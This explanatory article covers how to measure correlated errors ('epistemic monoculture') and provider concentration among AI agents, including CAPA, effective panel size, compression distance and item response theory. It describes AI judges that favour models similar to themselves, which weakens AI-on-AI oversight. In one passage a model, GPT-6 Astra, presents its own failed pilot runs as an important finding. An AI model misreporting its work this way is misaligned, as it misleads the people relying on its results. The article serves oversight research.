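# Detecting Epistemic Monoculture and Market Concentration among AI Agents

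## What are epistemic monoculture and market concentration among AI agents?

Epistemic monoculture is a state in which many AI agents share more beliefs, and especially more errors, than they would if they judged independently. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms dominate a market, here the one for AI agents and the models they run on. Both are properties of a whole population of agents, so studying agents one at a time will not reveal them.

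Suppose a firm asks five AI agents whether a supplier's invoice is genuine and pays if all five approve. Each agent lets through one false invoice in five. If the agents err independently, all five will approve the same false invoice about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But if they all run on the same model and have exactly the same blind spots, any invoice that fools one will fool the rest, and one false invoice in five will get through, the same rate as with a single agent. Real agents that share a model probably fall somewhere in between, since a model can give different answers when the wording of the task changes.

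*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case much like this one. Five fraud-detection agents are variants of a single base model, and fraudsters find a language pattern that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents miss the scheme. The system reports high confidence because the agents agree, and the fraud continues until human auditors find it.

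### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as searching, buying or trading to reach a goal, with limited human direction. Most of the agents discussed here are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by a repeating cycle in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

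A foundation model is a large trained model on which many agents and products are built. A provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that supplies foundation models or agents to users and other firms. A provider may sell several models, and hundreds of agents with different brand names may use the same model. The number of agents on sale is therefore a poor guide to either epistemic monoculture or market concentration.

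"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief. An agent's "belief" here means an answer that it reliably gives and acts on, and doesn't imply an inner life. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how a monoculture could arise if most people rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, and the agents' behaviour converges. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) defines the opposite condition, epistemic diversity, as the extent to which models with different data, designs or objectives produce different outputs from the same input. This is a looser idea than independent error, because two agents can word their reports differently and still make the same mistake.

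*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the enterprise LLM API market, in which businesses pay to call language models from their own software, by late 2025. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares.

### Why tests of single agents miss both

Both conditions are emergent properties of the population, so examining its members one at a time cannot reveal them. The table shows how four hypothetical agents might do on the same eight questions.

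| Agent | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | 4 of 8 |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | 4 of 8 |
| C | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | 4 of 8 |
| D | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 4 of 8 |

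These agents would all get the same score if tested separately, but they don't all miss the same questions. Error correlation measures how strongly two agents tend to be wrong on the same questions, on a scale from -1 to 1. It is 1 for A and B, which miss exactly the same questions, and -1 for A and D, which never miss the same one. It is 0 for A and C because C misses half of the questions that A misses and half of those that A gets right, so knowing that A got a question wrong doesn't help predict whether C did. If C had missed three of the four questions that A misses and one other, the correlation would be 0.5.

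B is therefore useless as a check on A because it repeats all of A's mistakes, while C would catch half of them. Emergence in this sense is not mysterious, since anyone could work this out by comparing the answer sheets. But testing a single agent yields a score, and two agents' scores do not determine how many mistakes they share. Market share is even harder to infer from such a test, because an agent's answers contain no information about how many other customers have bought the same model.

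Reid and colleagues argue in their 2025 report that agents that are each safe on their own may not be safe as a group. Much of the trouble they describe arises when agents interact, as when one agent defers to the apparent majority. Monoculture does not require interaction. Five agents that never exchange a message can all make the same mistake because they started out alike.

### Consensus and shared error

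Agreement among agents is harmful when they share an error, but from the outside it can look the same as agreement on a correct answer. Five agents that all name Paris as the capital of France agree because the answer is plain, as five independent experts would. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Gradient Institute, the Australian organisation behind the fraud example, says that when a monoculture fails, an overseer would see every agent reach the same conclusion with high confidence and none flag a problem. It suggests treating unanimity on ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning sign.

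Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used public test results to compare pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. They matched about 60% of the time. This is strong evidence against random error but weaker evidence of a common flaw, because one wrong option may be more tempting than the others to almost anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises the related objection that models may succeed together on easy questions and fail together on hard ones without depending on each other.

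A unanimous vote among language models is weaker evidence than it would be if the models judged independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. If the models had been independent, with the same individual accuracy, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

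A unanimous verdict from this panel is still good evidence, but it is wrong about one time in eleven instead of one in ten thousand. Some of these errors may be arguable, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, and a verdict marked wrong on such an item can be a defensible minority reading. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends that AI systems doing scientific work use reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each assessment before the reviewers see one another's.

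### Two conditions that can come apart

Kohli's nine judges made rather similar mistakes even though they came from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Buying from many suppliers would therefore not have given a buyer who used all nine a diverse set of errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which uses the term "epistemic monoculture", reports something similar for forecasting. Across 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation probably comes from how the paper measures error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would be identical on every question.

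A market can also be concentrated without being a monoculture, at least in principle. A single company could sell several models built from different data by different methods, or bundle many dissimilar algorithms into one product. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, analyse such a bundle and find that it can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they leave open whether anyone could build it in practice. In the data of Kim and colleagues, having the same supplier also seems to add little to shared error. In their set of 71 models, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than two models from different companies. In a larger set of mostly open models, the difference was nearer seven points.

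| | Agents share errors | Agents err independently |
|---|---|---|
| **Many providers** | Kohli's panel: seven companies, many of the same mistakes. Changing supplier is little help. | Competing companies, scattered mistakes. A second opinion is worth paying for. |
| **One provider** | The five invoice checkers. One flaw misleads them all, and one outage stops them all. | One company, models with different blind spots. Cross-checking works, but an outage or a price rise still reaches every customer. |

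Actual markets will fall somewhere between these extremes. Epistemic monoculture and market concentration need different remedies. Breaking up a dominant provider would leave its successors with much the same training data, and a dominant company that offered more varied models would still keep its hold on its customers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats the two as separate risks to the financial system. One is that correlated agents will herd and cause rapid market movements, and the other is that critical functions will all depend on a few cloud and model providers.

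### From cornfields to algorithms

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop or variety over a wide area. A standard example of the danger is the southern corn leaf blight, which destroyed about 15% of the crop in the US corn belt in 1970. According to the US National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, breeders had adopted a gene that made hybrid seed simpler to produce because it left corn plants without viable pollen, but it also made the plants more susceptible to one race of a fungus. When the weather suited the fungus, it spread over millions of acres and many varieties of corn.

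The point about many varieties also applies to AI. Crops that differ in most respects can all fail at once if they share one critical trait, and more varieties on the market do not necessarily mean more diversity, since companies may sell very similar plants under different names. The National Academies also distinguish uniformity from susceptibility. Uniform crops improve yield and quality, but they become dangerous when they share a weakness.

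Computer security borrowed the term "monoculture" in the early 2000s. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems exposed most of the world's computers to the same attacks at the same time. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next machine was very likely to run the same software. *CyberInsecurity* also noted that spare machines protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach them all through a shared weakness. When the report appeared, a trade-press story, *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (Ward, 2003), called "monoculture" a new term for Microsoft's operating-system monopoly. Monopoly and monoculture could be treated as the same thing in that case because one company sold the one dominant system, but with AI agents they have to be measured separately.

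The term "monoculture", as applied to decision-making algorithms, dates largely from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which showed that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even without a sudden shock. Later writers worried about outcome homogenization, in which the same person receives the same result from many supposedly separate decision makers. Hedden and Raghavan define algorithmic monoculture as the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, and polyculture as the use of different algorithms for different decisions. They warn against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture, and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. Unlike algorithmic monoculture, epistemic monoculture is defined by the errors that agents share, whatever the cause, so it can exist among agents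 that have no algorithm in common.

### What a monitor needs

Monitoring these conditions requires a quantity to measure, a baseline, a threshold and access to data. For monoculture, the quantity might be error correlation, or the rate at which agents agree when both are wrong. For concentration, it is some kind of market share, but shares of revenue, of requests and of money moved by agents can differ considerably. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to agents, suggests that monitors in finance could track agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular market segments or time windows, and the correlations between their actions.

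The baseline is the amount of agreement expected from independent agents. Statisticians describe it with a null model, and the choice of null model can determine the result. When Jo and colleagues added the difficulty of each question to their null model, much of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and the correlation between some pairs of AI models became slightly negative. They also found that the amount of monoculture they measured depended on which other AI models were in the comparison.

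The thresholds at which a monitor should act on correlation or concentration are less developed. *How are AI agents used?*, for example, leaves open how concentrated agents' money transfers must be before one failure can set off others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes risk indicators for whole markets of agents, including concentration of power. It also proposes hiding the exact triggers from participants, arguing that fixed, known targets invite gaming.

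Data may be the hardest of the four to get. Crop scientists have the same problem. They need to know how much land each variety covers to judge how vulnerable a harvest is, but seed companies keep their sales figures private, and according to the National Academies, the US Department of Agriculture had stopped collecting the acreage data that scientists once used instead. A firm that runs its own five invoice checkers can look up which model each one uses. But Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that no central party has the authority to require agents that meet on the open internet even to carry an identity.

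## How is excess agreement between agents measured?

Excess agreement is agreement beyond what a null model predicts. To measure it, researchers count how often agents agree and estimate how often independent agents would agree. They have counted identical wrong answers on multiple-choice tests, failures on the same items, and texts that mean or read much the same. Which of these they can count depends largely on whether there is an answer key.

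Two hypothetical agents, E and F, answer the same 100 four-option questions. E gets 70 right and F gets 75.

| | F right | F wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **E right** | 60 | 10 |
| **E wrong** | 15 | 15 |

The two agents choose the same wrong option on nine of the 15 questions that both miss, so they give the same answer to 69 questions in all. Even independent agents with the same accuracies would agree on about 55. They would both be right on 52.5 questions (0.70 × 0.75 of the hundred) and would choose the same wrong option on another 2.5 (0.30 × 0.25 × 1/3 of the hundred).

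### Agreement when both are wrong

The simplest correction is to ignore every question that either agent gets right:

agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer ÷ questions that both get wrong

For E and F this is 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6, nearly twice the one in three that random picks would give.

Kim and colleagues computed this figure for pairs drawn from more than 350 language models. Much of their data came from public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. A leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options.

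The 60% match rate already mentioned comes from Helm, where the chance rate was one third. Hugging Face questions have more answer options, so the chance rate there was only 12.7%, and the average pair matched on 42.3%. On Helm, 97.5% of pairs matched more often than chance, and on Hugging Face all of them did. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A match that close suggests a common origin, though answers alone can't prove one.

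To find out which models share errors, they fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Sharing a provider raised agreement by the two to seven percentage points already mentioned. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only on Hugging Face, raised it by 7.6 points. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. Two models of average accuracy from different companies matched on about 60% of their joint mistakes. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average (better than roughly five models in six), the regression predicts about 74%. The same increase in accuracy adds about five points on Hugging Face.

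The effect of accuracy is the most worrying of these results, because it suggests that buyers who all choose the best models will also end up with the most similar ones. It is also the easiest to explain away, because accurate models miss few questions, and those may be the ones with an unusually tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, since every good model would give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Measuring how much excess agreement remains under a null model that allows for such questions is a separate problem.

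The third dataset was a résumé-screening task that Kim and colleagues built. Twenty models rated all 1,800 pairings of 60 résumés with 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand. Ratings have no wrong option that two models could both choose, so the researchers correlated the models' residuals, meaning each model's rating minus the human one. If the human rating is 6 and two models give 8 and 9, the residuals are +2 and +3, and both models have erred in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Sharing a company made no clear difference. Some of that correlation is probably an artefact, as it was with the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings, so any error in it shifts both residuals in the same direction.

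Agreement when both agents are wrong is easy to compute and interpret, but it ignores how many questions both agents miss. E and F both miss 15 questions, twice the 7.5 expected of independent agents, but their score of 0.6 would be the same if they had both missed only five and given the same wrong answer on three. Kim and colleagues also point out that the measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, although some are closer to the truth and good models may choose those more often.

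### Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to use all the questions. They started from error consistency, an older measure that researchers devised to compare image classifiers with people. It counts the questions on which two agents are both right or both wrong, and corrects for chance. E and F are both right or both wrong on 75 questions, where independent agents would be expected to match on 60, so their error consistency is (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.375. But this measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so agents that missed the same questions but never gave the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

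Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) counts only identical answers:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two agents' accuracies and m is the number of options. For E and F, observed agreement is 0.69 and chance agreement is 0.55, so the score is 0.14 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.31. A score of 0 means the agents agree as often as independent agents with the same accuracies would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

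CAPA is called "probabilistic" because it uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to all the options before it answers, rather than only its top choice. Suppose that on a two-option question one model assigns the options 49% and 51%, a second assigns 51% and 49%, and a third assigns 99% and 1%. The first two models give different answers although they are almost identical. The second and third give the same answer, although the third is far more confident. CAPA multiplies two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, which gives the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random in proportion to its probabilities. This chance is about 0.5 for both pairs. (A model compared with itself scores below 1 unless it is certain of every answer.) If a provider doesn't release the probabilities, a researcher can give the chosen option a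 probability of 1, as in the calculation for E and F.

CAPA's null model assumes that wrong answers fall evenly across the wrong options, the same assumption behind the one-third baseline on Helm. If one wrong option attracts every agent, their agreement on it therefore counts as excess. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean many shared mistakes. For example, E and F agree on 14 more questions than chance predicts, but they share a wrong answer on 6.5 of those and are both right on the other 7.5. A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions would produce excess agreement of both kinds.

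Goel and colleagues' finding about judges makes CAPA interesting to anyone who uses one AI agent to check another. They selected 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, that also make sense without the options. They had 39 models answer every question with and without the options, and calculated CAPA scores from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judge models then decided, without an answer key, whether each answer written without the options was correct.

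Models whose answers were more similar to the judge's received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Answer quality explains much of this, since accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

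Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler mechanism could produce at least part of it. A judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with its own. If F graded E this way, it would accept the nine wrong answers they share and reject E's correct answers to the ten questions F got wrong. E would score 69 instead of 70, so the total would be nearly right despite 19 wrong verdicts. Kim and colleagues simulated judges of this type on the leaderboard data, using each judge's own answers as the key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, most of all those from the same provider, and underrated stronger ones.

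Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to make the judging fair, though it is a sensible precaution. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and were sometimes more biased.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra made an error that a judge with the same blind spot might miss. It ran a pilot experiment that allowed the models under test too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Whether another model would have caught the mistake depends on whether it shares the blind spot. Epoch's result on self-preference doesn't settle that, because a model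 might favour its own work for the style alone.

A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers often ends up better than the weaker model, and CAPA also predicted the size of this gain. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found that the strong model gained more when the two were less similar at the start (the correlation between CAPA score and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). This is some evidence that a low score reflects a real difference in what two models know.

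Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests. This agrees with the regression of Kim and colleagues, although the two studies share a leaderboard and so aren't quite independent. Their models are also about two years old. None of this establishes cause, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that similarity itself biases a judge would require making a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

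### The effective number of agents

CAPA and agreement when both are wrong describe pairs. A firm with ten agents on a panel has 45 pairs to look at, and what it wants to know is how much the panel as a whole is worth. The effective number of agents answers that in a single figure:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ is the average error correlation between them. The formula comes from survey statistics, where ten people from one household provide less information than ten people from different households.

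The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average error would have the same variance as the panel's. Let v be the variance of each agent's errors, a measure of how much they scatter. If N agents are independent, the variance of their average error is v ÷ N, so larger panels are steadier. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance is v(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N, which is larger when ρ is positive. Setting this equal to v divided by the effective number gives an effective number of N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

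With ten agents and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 10 ÷ 1.9, or about 5.3. With ρ = 0.5 it is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. So even a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call negligible, costs the panel nearly half its value. Adding agents helps less and less:

| Agents on the panel | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
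| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.998 |

The columns approach 10 and 2, which are 1 ÷ 0.1 and 1 ÷ 0.5. In general, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ when the correlation is positive. The formula's denominator is Nρ + (1 − ρ), which is larger than Nρ whenever ρ is less than 1, so the result stays below N ÷ Nρ, or 1/ρ. As N grows, the 1 − ρ term matters less and the result approaches that limit.

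The nine judges that Kohli tested on pairs of sentences had an average error correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96, and a panel of any size with that correlation could not exceed about 2.6. On two other sets of sentences, the effective number was 2.35 and 2.48. Kohli's comparison figures for human annotators were about twice as high, from 4.0 to 5.8. The panel's majority verdicts were right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. On the other two sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

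*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports a similar result for a larger panel. Its 21 judges, made by combining models with different prompts, had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more independence than a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat each of its members. The two results are compatible because whether a panel beats its best judge also depends on how unequal the judges are, which the effective number doesn't take into account.

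A single average for ρ doesn't show how the agents are grouped. If ten agents fall into two families of five, with identical errors within each family and independent errors between them, the average correlation is 0.44 and the formula correctly gives 2. Nine identical agents and one independent agent also amount to two separate opinions, but the formula gives 1.2. It assumes that every vote counts equally, so the nine identical votes outweigh the tenth. A buyer who noticed the pattern could drop eight of the nine and have a panel worth two independent agents. Kohli checked for this distortion with a second method that doesn't assume equal correlations, based on the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations (roughly, how much of the panel's variation follows one common pattern). The result was 2.16, almost the same as the formula's.

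A more serious limitation is that correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the agents in a group are wrong together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Every pair then has a correlation of 0, so the formula gives a count of three full agents. Yet all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, compared with an eighth for independent agents. The example is contrived, but anyone who mainly fears a unanimous mistake, like the firm with five invoice checkers, should also count unanimous mistakes directly.

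### Free text with no answer key

Agents mostly produce free text, such as reports, plans, messages and code, and there is usually no list of correct answers to compare it with. Without one, researchers can't count shared errors. They can instead measure how similar the texts are, in the hope that agents that write similar texts also make similar errors.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) was an early attempt. They defined generative monoculture as output that varies less than the human writing a model learned from, and measured the variation in a chosen attribute. For a category such as positive or negative tone, they used entropy, which is 1 bit for ten book reviews split evenly, 0.47 bits for a nine-to-one split and 0 if all ten are the same. For the set of algorithms in a program, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of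 items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If one program uses sorting and hashing and another uses sorting and recursion, they share one algorithm out of three, so their index is 1/3.

Wu and colleagues compared Goodreads reviews of 742 books with reviews that language models wrote of the same books. People's average verdicts ranged from very negative to very positive, but one of the models they tested gave nearly every book a very positive average verdict. In a coding task, the models also used a narrower range of algorithms than people did, but their programs were more often correct and efficient, so narrowing can be an improvement. Because this method compares one model with its human sources, it can detect monoculture in a single model, but it can't by itself show whether two models have narrowed towards the same outputs.

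Distance between meanings does compare models with one another. Another program, called an embedding model, turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, and the distance is 1 minus that:

distance between meanings = 1 − cosine similarity

The two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and researchers average the distance over many answers to the same prompts.

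The distance between two texts depends on the embedding model, and a value of 0.4 has no precise meaning. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) tried to quantify the monotony of AI-generated text for the organisation AlgorithmWatch and concluded that measuring meaning is close to impossible. The distance is also just as small when two agents repeat the same falsehood as when they repeat the same truth, which is a problem for monitoring.

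### Compression distance

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared models' text without considering its meaning. They proposed that models that produce text in the same way tend to fail in the same way, and that the order and structure of a model's text should show traces of how it works. In theory, the difference between two texts is the length of the shortest program that turns one into the other. No algorithm can find that length in general, so they estimated it with a file compressor.

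A compressor, like the one behind a ZIP file, shortens a text by exploiting whatever is repetitive or predictable in it. If two texts share phrases or habits of construction, joining them and compressing the result takes less space than compressing them separately, because the first text helps to predict the second. Writing C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) for that of the two texts joined end to end, the formula is:

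compression distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two answers each compress to 400 bytes. If they are near copies, the joined text might compress to 410 bytes, and the distance is 10 ÷ 400, or 0.025. If they have almost nothing in common, it might compress to 790 bytes, for a distance of 0.975. If the first answer contains half the information in the second, the joined text compresses to 600 bytes, and the distance is 0.5.

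Raw compression distance also picks up uninteresting differences, such as length and choice of characters. Suppose one answer compresses to 100 bytes, and a much longer one that contains it word for word compresses to 900. Compressed together, they take up barely more than 900 bytes, yet the distance is (900 − 100) ÷ 900, or about 0.89. Similarly, an answer full of digits and bullet points will look far from one in plain prose, whatever the two models have in common.

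The permutation control removes these effects. Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times (in English text, a byte is usually one character). A shuffled answer has the same length and the same characters in the same proportions, but it no longer contains words or sentences. They also measured the compression distance between shuffled answers. Then, for each prompt, they fitted a straight line that predicts the distance between two models' real answers from the distance between their shuffled ones. The score is the real distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over the prompts. Two pairs of models with nearly the same raw distance, 0.675 and 0.678, scored −0.047 and +0.013. The first pair's answers were closely matching one-line titles, while the second pair's had the same content in different amounts of detail.

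The control was essential because, without it, pairs with a larger compression distance shared slightly more wrong answers, the opposite of what one would expect. Only the part of the distance left over after the control was associated with fewer shared wrong answers.

To test the score, Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts, then gave the same models ten unrelated benchmarks in subjects including mathematics, science and general knowledge. For every pair, they took the questions that at least one model got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. E and F would score 9 out of 40, or 0.225. They then corrected for chance, using a more careful baseline than CAPA does. Their baseline is the rate at which the other 36 models gave matching answers when they were wrong on the same question. If a question leads every model to the same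 wrong answer, that agreement therefore raises the chance rate and not the excess.

Pairs with a higher diversity score shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation, after allowing for accuracy and distance between meanings, was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. This effect is consistent but weak, since it accounts for only about 5% of the differences between pairs, and only four of the ten benchmarks individually gave a result clearly distinguishable from zero. The average weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 with two better embedding models measuring the distance between meanings. It strengthened to −0.257 when Tieman and Markou removed each model's general tendencies to isolate what was specific to the pair, so the effect doesn't seem to come from a few odd models. Distance between meanings hardly predicted shared failure once they had allowed for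 accuracy.

As a practical test, Tieman and Markou took the 200 panels that were most diverse by their score, out of the 501,942 possible panels of five from 38 models. Under majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from panels of similar accuracy. They also gave more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. When the rule required four votes out of five, the diverse panels mostly just abstained more often.

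This is a useful gain from just running a compressor over old chat logs, and it requires no answer key once someone has shown that the score works. But it is much too weak to certify that any particular pair of models is independent. The effect also shrank with gzip and bzip2, common compressors that pick up less of a text's structure. So far, the link between how models write and how they fail has been shown only for single answers to test questions. Agents that use tools and read one another's messages could behave differently, and Tieman and Markou leave that for later work.

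The measures that count errors need each agent's answer to every question, which published test scores don't include. Goel and colleagues ask developers to release those answers alongside the scores, and Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track the correlations continuously.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | Answers from both agents to the same multiple-choice questions, and a key | How often both are wrong, and whether one wrong option tempts everyone |
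| CAPA | The same, plus the probability of each option where available | Whether the excess comes from shared mistakes or from being right together |
| Effective number of agents | A record of right and wrong for every agent on the same items | Which agents duplicate one another, and group failures that don't appear in pairs |
| Spread compared with human text | Human writing similar to the training data, and an attribute to compare | Whether different models have narrowed in the same direction |
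| Distance between meanings | Answers to the same prompts, and an embedding model | Whether the shared content is true |
| Compression distance with shuffled control | Answers from many models to the same prompts, and a good compressor | Whether any answer is wrong, and most of the variation in shared failure |

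## When does agreement show monoculture, and when are the questions merely easy or hard?

Agents can agree on a test simply because some of its questions are easy and others are hard. Nearly every agent gets the easy ones right and many get the hard ones wrong, so even agents with nothing in common tend to fail on the same questions.

Suppose two hypothetical agents, G and H, take a test of 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Each has a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 30% chance with a hard one, and G's result on a question has no bearing on H's. On average, they would do this well:

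| | Both right | Only G right | Only H right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 hard questions | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| All 200 questions | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Expected from their scores alone | 72 | 48 | 48 | 32 |

Both agents score 60%. If their errors were independent across the whole test, we would expect them to miss 32 questions in common, but they miss 50, and their error correlation is 0.375. The correlation is 0 among the easy questions and 0 among the hard ones, so the overall correlation comes entirely from combining easy and hard questions in one test.

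Neither CAPA nor the baseline that Kim and colleagues used accounts for this, because both treat every question as equally hard. This is the main criticism that Jo and colleagues make. Two of them had earlier helped make the case for worrying about monoculture. Garg co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, and Raghavan co-wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

### Item response theory

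Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Jo and colleagues used it as a null model. In its one-dimensional form:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + b)

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1.28 becomes 90% and −0.52 becomes 30%. So if G and H have an ability of 0 and a is always 1, b is 1.28 for the easy questions and −0.52 for the hard ones. A stronger model with an ability of 1 would get about 99% of the easy questions right and 68% of the hard ones.

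A computer estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the table of right and wrong answers. Under the null model, the AI models answer independently once ability and difficulty are fixed. The residual correlation is the agreement beyond what the null model predicts.

To compute it, score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtract the fitted probability. On a hard question, G's residual is +0.7 if it is right and −0.3 if it is wrong. Next, multiply G's residual by H's on every question. When both are wrong the product is 0.09, when both are right it is 0.49, and when only one is right it is −0.21. Over the 100 hard questions, these add up to 4.41 + 4.41 − 8.82, or 0. The easy questions also give 0, so the residual correlation is 0, as it should be. (Jo and colleagues also subtract each model's average residual first, in case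 the fit is too generous or too harsh to that model.)

If agents really do share errors, their errors remain correlated after adjusting for question difficulty. If G and H still missed 70 hard questions each, but 64 of them were the same, their raw correlation would be 0.69 and their residual correlation 0.5.

### What difficulty explains

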